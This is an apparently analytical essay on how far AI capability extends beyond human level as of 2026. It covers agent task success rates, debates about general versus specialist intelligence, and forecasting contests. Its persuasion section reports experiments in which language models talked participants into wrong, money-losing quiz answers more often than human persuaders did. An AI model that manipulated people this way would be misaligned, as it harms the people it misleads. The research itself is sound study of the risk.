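AI companies have begun to report how well their models do their staff's work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could act as a "research intern", carrying out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI published more detailed estimates in November, under the subtitle *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

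| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing *inference and serving code*, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering.

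This does not fit a simple division between verifiable and open-ended work, because models had trouble writing serving code even though programmers can test whether it works and how fast it runs. Perhaps the code has to work with a large existing system in ways that are hard to test, or perhaps these tasks were longer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares the longest tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside companies with the lengths that forecasters would expect. For the same models, estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, which came from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The forecast in *AI 2027*, an influential 2025 scenario about very rapid AI progress, was more than 100 times too high.

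Naam's method gave 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's, which was about 9 minutes. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

The 80% standard makes the gap look especially large. We can see this by fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's figures, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges. The calculation is rough because it relies on two points and extends the curve to much shorter tasks.

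| Estimated length of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents succeed half the time | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Agents succeed 80% of the time | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks but remained unreliable on short ones, so progress can look rapid or very slight depending on the threshold. Even the 50% horizon was only about two hours inside OpenAI, far less than the work week that METR found.

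One of several objections Naam discusses is that some real tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a problem caused by a broken machine, or to make a wrong idea work. If 15% of tasks were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, no agent could reach 80%. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because people have usually completed them.

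Critics also suggested that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies. Naam replies in part that this is hard to check because Anthropic has not published equally detailed data. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, in which case a steady success rate could hide real progress. OpenAI reports that its agents are taking on increasingly complex tasks.

Tests outside the AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate how useful models are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

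### Research without step-by-step instructions

*ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests how much models depend on being told what to do. It has 60 research projects in 11 fields, including biology, astronomy and robotics. Each project comes in four versions with the same data, goal and marking scheme.

For example, an agent might receive measurements of something that changes over space and time and have to predict what happens next. The versions differ as follows:

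- The easiest gives the equation and a step-by-step procedure for solving it.
- Another gives only the type of equation and some suitable methods.
- A harder one gives only the data and the goal.
- The last also includes irrelevant information.

Across 18 combinations of models and agent software, the average score was 50.9 out of 100 with the full procedure and 29.1 with only the method. Removing the method as well lowered the average only slightly, to 26.6, and irrelevant information made almost no difference. The models' main difficulty was therefore turning a known method into a working procedure.

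The average includes some fairly weak models. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its most intensive setting, scored 71.8 with the full procedure and 51.6 with only the data and goal. With less computing time, it scored 40.9 in the second condition, so a model can overcome part of the difficulty by spending longer on the problem.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that AI is still far from doing whole research projects independently. But they compared models only with one another, and human scientists would probably also do worse without a procedure. To find out whether models depend on instructions more than scientists do, we would need to give scientists the same tasks with and without a procedure.

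A program marks the results of every version, so even the hardest projects are verifiable. They are open-ended only in how to reach the goal. In METR's judgement tasks, it is also hard to say what counts as a good answer. A model could become excellent at finding its own way to a clear goal and still be poor at choosing goals.

### A lasting gap or a delay?

Models may do worse on open-ended tasks because the skills they learn on verifiable tasks don't carry over. If so, more training in mathematics and programming will not help much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, seems to favour this kind of explanation. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said, according to The Yale Review.

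The gap could also be temporary. Developers have trained models most heavily on tasks where feedback is easy to get, and may not yet have trained them much on judgement. If an expert needs two hours to assess one proposed research project, assessing 10,000 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work, whereas a computer can run 10,000 short programs in minutes. Companies could still pay for the expert assessments, or train another model to imitate them.

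If models could not improve at open-ended work at all, their scores should have stayed flat, and they have not. METR's 2025 paper found that models did much worse on "messier" tasks, but improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on tasks of two to four hours in seven months. In ASI-Bench, newer models did better than older ones when they had only the data and goal:

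| Older model → newer model | Score with full procedure | Score with only data and goal | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.6 → 62.8 | 29.3 → 40.9 | 28.3 → 21.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 52.5 → 72.3 | 31.7 → 40.7 | 20.8 → 31.6 |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 54.0 → 63.1 | 30.3 → 33.1 | 23.7 → 30.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 → Kimi K3 | 44.4 → 55.8 | 19.8 → 27.8 | 24.7 → 28.0 |

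The gap narrowed only between the two OpenAI models, which Zhou and colleagues ran at the same setting. It widened in the other three pairs, where models gained more with the full procedure than without it. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, and Claude Opus 5 had only one run instead of three. But the table doesn't show that the gap is closing in general.

Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up on several measures around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, so it warned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. A gap in ability between the two kinds of task can therefore widen even while models improve at everything.

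None of this evidence covers the most open-ended work well. METR's judgement tasks are new, so nobody yet knows how quickly models are improving at them. If later models make no progress on them while time horizons on programming tasks keep doubling, that would be good evidence of a lasting failure of skills to transfer. If scores rise, we will still not know why, because companies rarely disclose what they trained a model on.

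A controlled experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers could train one copy of a model further on mathematics and programming only, and another on research plans that experts had assessed. They would then test both on a different kind of judgement, such as advising a hospital on which services to expand:

- If the first copy improved, skills from verifiable tasks would be carrying over to open-ended ones.
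- If only the second improved, judgement would carry over between fields, but developers would have to train it directly.
- If neither improved, developers might have to train each kind of judgement separately.

The last result would support much of David Hugh-Jones's prediction that AI will master fields one by one. The gap in each field would then be temporary, and how long it lasted would depend mostly on how quickly developers could collect expert feedback.

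## Must a good learner specialise?

A learner has to specialise to some extent, because the assumptions that help it with some problems will mislead it on others. But the problems people care about have enough in common that one learner can be good at many of them. Some sceptics argue that general ability is mathematically impossible or a waste of resources. If they are right, no amount of expert feedback will produce a single system that excels at everything.

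### The "no free lunch" theorem

The mathematical argument rests on the *no free lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it for yes-or-no questions. If every possible problem counts equally, every learner averages 50% correct on cases it has not seen.

Suppose someone has eaten three kinds of red berry, all of them safe, and has to guess about two more. There are four possibilities, and the theorem treats them as equally likely. The table shows how many correct guesses three strategies would get:

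| Truth about the new berries | Guess that both are safe | Guess that both are poisonous | Guess that only the first is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first safe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the second safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every strategy averages one correct guess out of two, even one that predicts poison because the first three berries were safe. The average stays at half for any number of new berries, because each one is safe in exactly half of the possibilities.

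The no free lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists over generalists, though people often use it to argue that AI researchers should build a separate learner for each field. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) objects that if all possibilities are equally likely, the cases a learner has seen are no evidence about the rest. Someone who had eaten a thousand safe berries would have no idea whether the next one was safe. Specialists would be no better off, since a cardiologist with 10,000 past patients could only guess about the next. The theorem shows that every learner has to assume something about the world, but not how narrow that assumption has to be.

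A second version of the theorem holds without the assumption that all problems are equally likely. In this version, for every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly and another learner would do perfectly. This limit matters in practice only if such problems come up.

### What real problems have in common

Goldblum and colleagues argue that one broad assumption works in many fields, namely that simple explanations are more likely than complicated ones. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces some data. A very short program can print "01" half a million times, but a program that prints the results of a million coin flips usually has to contain more or less the whole list.

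Nearly all possible data resemble the coin flips. If we choose a string of ones and zeros at random, the chance that some program at least *k* digits shorter can produce it is at most 2^(1−*k*). The chance of saving even 21 digits out of a million is therefore at most about one in a million. Real data are very different, because the world has regularities. Photographs contain large areas of similar colour, and illnesses tend to cause the same symptoms in different people.

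Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one kind of learner can use regularities in unrelated fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained image-recognition neural networks on the pictures. Such networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which made no sense for this data. The networks still did well, and their bias towards simple rules accounted for most of their success.

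Language models also seem to be biased towards simple patterns. The researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which follow a short formula. The model assigned lower probabilities to sequences with more complicated formulas, and larger versions had a stronger bias towards simple ones. Even untrained networks with random weights produced simple sequences more often than expected by chance.

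These experiments show that one *type* of network can learn about flights, adverts and pictures. A single trained network that is superhuman at all three would be a much greater achievement. The experiments are still good evidence against the claim that the theorem rules out a general learning method.

If different problems do need different methods, a computer can choose between them. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a program tried 100 million models on 20,000 test cases and picked the best, there is a more than 99% probability that the model's score on new cases would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. So the theorem is no reason to think a person has to pick the right learner for each job.

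### The case for superhuman specialists

The AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts that machines will surpass people but objects to calling any intelligence general. In February 2026, he and three colleagues set out this view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people seem general only because we judge ourselves by the things we can do. Evolution made us good at walking, seeing and planning because our ancestors needed these abilities to survive. We are bad at many other things, such as navigating by echoes as bats do.

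The main example is Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards. A free program would beat him in nearly every game, and writing a program that strong is no longer especially hard. On this view, calling Carlsen brilliant at chess is like calling someone a brilliant swimmer when every fish is faster.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists make better use of limited resources. A system that divided a fixed amount of energy between infinitely many tasks would have almost nothing for each. They point to AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that one problem. Learning several tasks can also cause negative transfer, where learning one task worsens performance on another. They think tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding laundry should be given to separate AIs.

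The energy argument holds for infinitely many tasks, but people do a finite number of jobs, and those jobs overlap. Suppose a system needs 60 units of computing power to learn language and basic facts, then 4 more for each occupation. Ten specialists trained separately would need 640 units, while one system could learn the basics once and then all ten occupations with 100 units in total. Training one system for all of them would save nothing if the occupations had nothing in common.

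A generalist can be better than people without being the best machine at anything. A general system might play chess much worse than Stockfish and still beat Carlsen easily. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a system with people, so a generalist could meet it even if specialist machines were better. The paper also argues that companies might prefer specialists if they were cheaper or more reliable, but a superhuman generalist could exist even if companies chose not to use it.

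Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that researchers aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of general intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

This proposal is almost as ambitious as the idea it would replace. Most people would call a system superintelligent once it had learned to outperform every cardiologist, contract lawyer and novelist. Even if each copy could master only one occupation, a developer could train a separate copy for each. The paper therefore disputes the word "general" much more than the prospect of broad superhuman ability.

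In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview with Google's James Manyika, LeCun cites the no free lunch theorems as a reason why no intelligence can be completely general. But he also has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in all domains. His disagreement with more optimistic researchers is about how and when this will happen. He thinks that language models are the wrong approach, partly because they do not plan by predicting the consequences of actions, and that AI still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs.

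### LeCun and Hassabis on what "general" means

The argument became public in December 2025, after LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

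*Universal intelligence* would mean acting intelligently in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis accepts that no real system can do this and that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. He calls a system *general* if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares the brain to a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure. When LeCun said that people "suck" at chess, Hassabis replied that it is amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone science and the Boeing 747.

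Goldfeder and colleagues answer that assuming "enough time and memory" avoids the problem. In the match against AlphaZero, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second. A person could in principle follow the same program with pen and paper, but at one position a minute, without a break, they would need about 133 years to repeat one second of its search.

They add that people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, a rule for whether to operate based on 40 symptoms would have to cover about 1.1 trillion combinations. If the answers followed no pattern, a doctor would have to learn each one separately, and just reading them at 10 bits per second would take about 3,500 years.

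The brain cannot learn everything, but most of the problems that people cannot learn to solve are ones nobody needs to solve. Real illnesses, for example, follow patterns that doctors can learn. Chess shows that there are exceptions, since Carlsen cannot play like Stockfish. But developers can give a machine more memory and faster processors, so Carlsen's limits tell us little about what machines can learn.

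### How quickly does a learner acquire new skills?

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, reached a similar view earlier. His 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, uses the no free lunch theorem to argue that human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human.

In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, taking account of what it already knew and how much practice it had. If two beginners reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has learned more efficiently. If the first had already played a similar game for years, the comparison would be unfair.

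This definition makes breadth a matter of degree that researchers can test. Goldfeder and colleagues say their own definition is closest to this one, but they object to Chollet's use of people as the benchmark. They also object to calling human intelligence "general" in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction.

GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 is impressive but hard to score by Chollet's definition. The model learned the games quickly, but the score must also account for its huge amount of earlier training.

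### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think intelligence means doing "more with less", or solving many problems with a few ideas. Their example is the inverse square law. Someone who learns that the force of gravity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles can use the same rule for electric charges.

A calculator has a separate method for each kind of sum and cannot adapt one to a new purpose. Krakauer and colleagues say that a gifted mathematician is not a "vast assemblage of diverse calculators", and may even be bad at arithmetic. They suspect that language models are more like the calculators. Developers train language models to do well on one test after another, so a model may learn a huge number of separate tricks without underlying understanding.

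People can also learn a rule by being told it. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols went together in two different situations. The brains of both developed a similar pattern of activity as they worked out which situation they were in. People who were told the rule developed this pattern within minutes, but the monkeys could not be taught in words.

Whether language models do more with less is partly an empirical question. A model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board, which looks like a compact idea that explains many moves. But another study concluded that this representation was a large collection of rules of thumb. More recently, Astra wrote short rules for unfamiliar games, which looked much more like what Krakauer and colleagues have in mind. But they also expect intelligence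 to use few resources, and Astra used a lot in its attempts at these games.

### What if human experts are collections of tricks too?

Kilov replied in March 2026 that most human experts would fail this test. Kilov accepts that the inverse square law is an example of doing more with less, but considers such cases rare. The evidence on chess patterns, doctors outside their specialty and experts facing new rules suggests that people usually do "more with more" by learning a separate response to each of many situations.

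One of Kilov's examples is a 1998 chess event in which Garry Kasparov and an opponent each played with a computer's help. Kasparov had beaten this opponent 4–0 a month earlier, but this time they drew 3–3. The computers did the calculating for both players, which removed much of Kasparov's advantage. Kilov concludes that Kasparov's dominance came from recognising patterns and calculating quickly. However, six games are too few to show much, and Kasparov may simply have been less used to playing this way.

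Kilov also doubts that great scientists have a general method for making discoveries. According to one theory, they try many ideas without knowing which will work, and each attempt has roughly the same chance of success. If 10,000 people flipped a coin 20 times, about 200 would get at least 15 heads by luck. (Kilov says about ten, which understates the point.) A few scientists might likewise have several breakthroughs without any special insight. In support, Kilov cites a finding that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their career. But that finding doesn't show that every scientist has the same chance of writing an influential paper.

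Kilov argues that if we call human experts intelligent anyway, we should say the same of a machine that works like them. Kilov imagines an "archipelago of experts" of millions of specialised modules. One might diagnose eye diseases, another organise deliveries and another read legal documents. No deep principle would unite them, but together they would count as a general intelligence.

On Kilov's view, the finding that human skill consists mostly of knowledge specific to one domain makes broad machine ability easier to achieve. A machine could match an expert with enough specialised knowledge and would not need some mysterious general insight. It could also have many experts' worth of knowledge, because it doesn't have to acquire it all in one lifetime. The argument against general superintelligence starts from the same finding but infers that broad machine ability is unlikely.

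Storing that much knowledge would be easy. A chess master is thought to know 50,000 patterns. If an expert in each of 500 domains knew as many, there would be 25 million patterns, which at 100 bytes each would fit on a memory stick. Collecting them is much harder, because many domains have no equivalent of the millions of recorded or simulated games that chess programs learn from. As David Hugh-Jones argues, weak transfer therefore makes broad ability slow and expensive to build, but not impossible.

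Kilov may also underestimate how much experts rely on general principles. A list of separate tricks would not explain how the PhD students sorted physics problems by the laws involved. If principles matter more than Kilov thinks, a collection of narrow modules would be a poorer substitute for human experts. But skills would then also transfer more widely, which weakens the case against a single general system.

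### Can one mind be smarter than another?

Kevin Kelly objects to the whole idea of "smarter than humans" in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could, but this doesn't make it smarter than we are.

Kelly is right that there is often no correct way to rank two minds. Suppose one system scores 8 for mathematics and 3 for diplomacy, while another scores 5 and 6. Which is better depends on how much we value each skill. But a third system that scores 9 for both is better than either, however we weigh the two skills. Superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, would be like the third system, because it has to be far ahead of people in virtually every domain, and we can check this one domain at a time.

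Kelly's second argument is that such a system would face trade-offs. He says engineers can't make one machine the best at everything, and a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. Different machines can beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Trade-offs apply when resources are fixed, but more resources can improve many abilities at once. A modern phone takes worse photographs than a professional camera but better ones than most cameras of thirty years ago, and it also replaces a map, a calculator and a torch. The comparison with industrial machines isn't very reassuring either. Weavers lost their work to looms that could only weave, and a group of specialised AI systems could likewise outperform people at nearly every job even if no single system did.

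In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) extend the idea that intelligence has many dimensions. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Anyone could combine performance across these into a single score, but equally reasonable weights could produce a very different one.

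One view is that AI is a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. An image program may recognise thousands of objects and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On this view, such mistakes do not prove that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that people do. Nor does a high score on an IQ test show that an AI is good at other things. A person's score is informative because it tends to go with other abilities, which may not be true of an AI's score.

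Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain uneven, with some abilities far above ours and others below. They think this is much more likely than AI surpassing people at virtually everything, because machines work so differently from brains. Their argument is good evidence for unevenness but weaker evidence that AI's weakest abilities will stay below human level. Suppose people score 50 on three tests and an AI scores 90, 60 and 20. A later AI that scores 99, 85 and 55 is still uneven but ahead of people on all three. Something like this happened with ARC-AGI-3, where the best scores rose from below 1% to 100% within months. Other weaknesses, such as poor manual dexterity, may last much longer.

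### One learner or many specialists?

Most of these arguments apply to a single learner with limited resources. Developers can avoid negative transfer by keeping specialists separate, and can add new ones without retraining the old. Some current models do something similar by sending each query to only part of their network. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that one system might match the best specialists if it were divided this way.

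A collection of specialists still has to decide which one should handle each problem. A patient who is always tired might have a heart condition, a thyroid problem or depression. If the system chooses the right specialist 90% of the time, and that specialist is right 95% of the time, it will solve about 86% of cases, assuming the wrong specialist never succeeds. If a long project passes between specialists ten times, and each handover has a 90% chance of going well, all ten will go well only about 35% of the time. Kilov says little about how the islands of the archipelago would work together.

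| Argument | Does it limit a single learner? | Does it limit many specialists? |
|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | Yes, but mainly on problems without useful patterns | Yes, in the same way, because the whole collection is also a learner |
| Limited resources | Yes, though tasks with shared basics cost less to learn together | Partly, because each specialist adds to the total cost |
| Negative transfer | Yes, unless training or design prevents it | Mostly not, if the specialists are separate |
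| No single scale of intelligence | No | No |
| Choosing and combining skills | Yes, but it can draw on everything it knows at once | Yes, and the problem grows with the number of handovers |
| Problems unlike any in training | Yes, unless it learns new tasks quickly | Yes, unless at least one part learns new tasks quickly |

A fixed set of specialist modules has the most trouble with unfamiliar problems. When a new disease appears, no module has trained on it, and the patterns that other modules have learned may be misleading. Human specialists face the same problem, but they can study the disease and become experts in it. A collection of modules that could not do this would fall behind whenever the world changed, however many experts it contained. This is a good reason to measure AI by how quickly it learns, as Chollet proposes, and as Goldfeder and colleagues do too. The no free lunch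 theorem does not prevent a machine from learning new fields faster than people do.

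## How much room is there above people outside games?

Outside games, some kinds of work leave much more room above people than others. In 2026 AI went far beyond human mathematicians at solving open problems, but it only matched the best human forecasters at predicting world events. So even a machine that learned every field might be only slightly better than leading experts in many of them, which would fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

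### The argument that games mislead

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep control of, as they have with electricity and the internet. They call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

They argue in part that chess gives a misleading idea of how far machines can surpass people. They accept that machines are dramatically better than people at chess, and attribute this to the slowness of human thought. In many other areas, they think, results depend so much on chance that some mistakes are unavoidable (they call this *irreducible error*), and people already make almost as few as possible.

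They also think AI should be compared with "people acting with the help of AI" rather than with a person working alone, because people use tools, including AI.

Timothy B. Lee reached a similar view in late 2023. In chess, the whole board is visible and the effect of each move is certain, so more computing power always helps. Lee argues in Understanding AI that most other work depends at least as much on knowledge. Suppose a physics student reaches the limits of what physicists know after reading 20 textbooks. Reading 180 more would not give the student a superhuman understanding, because they would mostly repeat the first 20. For the same reason, Lee expects AI to level off around human performance on many tasks.

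Lee doesn't rule out machines that eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task, but rejects the idea that one system will do so quickly enough to take over the world. Knowing a lot about French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket, so the best AI for designing rockets will probably come from companies that already know about rockets.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that comparing AI with people who use AI makes their conclusion true by definition, because whenever AI improves, so does the team of person and AI. Garry Kasparov began promoting such teams in chess in 1998, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

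Their comparison is useful for working out who will have power, because a person who directs a strong system is powerful even without contributing any ideas. It is less useful for measuring headroom. To measure that, we could check whether the team does worse without the person. If it doesn't, the team's score shows only what the machine can do alone.

### The best chess player in Skewers

In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, makes fun of the idea that people are near the top. The main character, Mr Humman, is a small-town amateur who believes he is a "top tier" chess player. He thinks players above that level have different strengths but none is really better than another.

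When an International Master visits the town, Humman estimates his own chance of winning at 40%. A young woman points out that this would require a rating of about 2330, only 70 points below the minimum she gives for the title. Humman loses badly but doesn't realize how badly. Afterwards, he admits that the master plays faster, but he can't imagine how the master's moves could be better than his own, because he already knows the rules and all the tactics he has heard of.

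The woman says that Humman's arguments prove too much. If nobody can be smarter than a human because intelligence has many dimensions, then a human can't be smarter than a squirrel either. She also points out that a human brain has to fit through the mother's hips at birth and run on about 20 watts, while a computer could fill a large building.

The story shows why our own impression of headroom is unreliable. Someone who could see what the master's moves achieved would already be a much better player than Humman. But it doesn't show that every task has as much headroom as chess. Humman would probably have been right to say that nobody could be much better than him at tic-tac-toe. Narayanan and Kapoor also give chance as a reason to expect little headroom, and we can test that reason one field at a time.

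### What is the best possible forecast?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

One common measure of forecasts is the *Brier score*. For a yes-or-no question, it is

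score = (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (The Good Judgment Project added the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and someone forecasts exactly that. They score 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so their expected score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

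No other forecast does better on average:

| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The forecaster can reduce only the second term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who says 0.6 when the true probability is between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore within 0.01 of the best possible expected score, and even a superintelligence could not do much better.

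The weak point in this argument is the phrase "true probability". Suppose we study 100 close elections of a kind that the governing party wins 70% of the time. A better-informed forecaster might discover that the party has a 90% chance in half of them and a 50% chance in the other half. The best expected score then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, because some of what looked like chance was ignorance. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that we can't tell from our position how random the world is.

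### Equal to the best people, or far above them?

FutureEval, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, has professionals and AI programs forecast the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of AI programs against a team of professionals since 2024. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | AI team's average score |
|---|---|
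| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. A gap of 20 points means that when the AI team gave the right answer 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a gap of 0.26 points, they would have given it 50.1%. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than 90% of the time.

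These were the ten best AI programs. A team of all 274 programs scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual AI program, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people came first and second in spring 2026, and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by 20 August, AI programs held five of the top ten places in the summer contest, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first time an AI had won the contest.

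An AI program can win the cup without being far better than people. The contest has only about fifty questions, so the winner is likely to be lucky as well as good. The leading AI program had 661 points in August, and the best person had 621.

A third comparison, ForecastBench, also puts AI about level with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* said the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for it in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that AI is being compared with people who "left the track two years ago". FutureEval doesn't have this problem, because AI and people answer the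 same questions in the same season.

The first prediction has therefore held so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says events are already falsifying it. One of its reasons is that AI has overtaken the median member of the public, but the prediction was about trained forecasters.

Parity doesn't show that the prediction will keep holding either. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Kasparov would beat Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won by only 4–2, then lost the rematch a year later, and computers went on to improve far past the champion's level.

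If the best human forecasters were near the limit, AI scores would rise until they matched theirs and then level off. The last two FutureEval seasons fit this pattern, but the change between them is too small and uncertain to tell us much. If the AI team scores around zero for several more years while AI keeps improving at other things, that will be good evidence of a ceiling. A score of +20 would show that professionals had missed a lot that was predictable.

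### Can AI out-persuade people?

Persuasion is another field where more intelligence might not help much, because the other person can always refuse. A reader of AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, suggests why their prediction should hold. People notice when someone is getting in the way of what they want, work out how, and change their behaviour, so a method of persuasion that works at first may stop working.

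*AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a 2025 debate experiment as evidence against the prediction. In that study, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two differed. Without those facts, it was not clearly more persuasive than people.

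This is a modest advantage over ordinary people, and changing one's mind in a debate requires no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to studies of this kind. In one earlier test, the largest sacrifice anyone made was giving a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

Another 2025 experiment, by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, comes closer to testing the prediction. People earned money for answering quiz questions correctly while a persuader tried to talk them into a particular answer. The persuader was either a person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When arguing for a wrong answer, Claude succeeded about 46% of the time and the human persuaders about 35%.

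Participants lost money when they believed the AI, so in one sense it persuaded them to act against their own interests. But they thought they were choosing the right answer, not knowingly giving something up. The human persuaders were also members of the public, and an experienced salesperson or fraudster might have done better than either they or the AI did.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* also mentions suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Such cases show that AI can contribute to terrible harm, but they aren't evidence of how AI compares with a skilled human manipulator. The two experiments used models that are well out of date, so today's models may have a larger lead. A better test would compare today's models with trained negotiators, using participants who know what they stand to lose.

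### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the clearest case outside games of AI going far beyond people. As late as June 2026, the best mathematicians still seemed to be ahead. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, gave AI models ten research problems whose solutions nobody had published. The best model solved six, according to *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026), or "six or seven", according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

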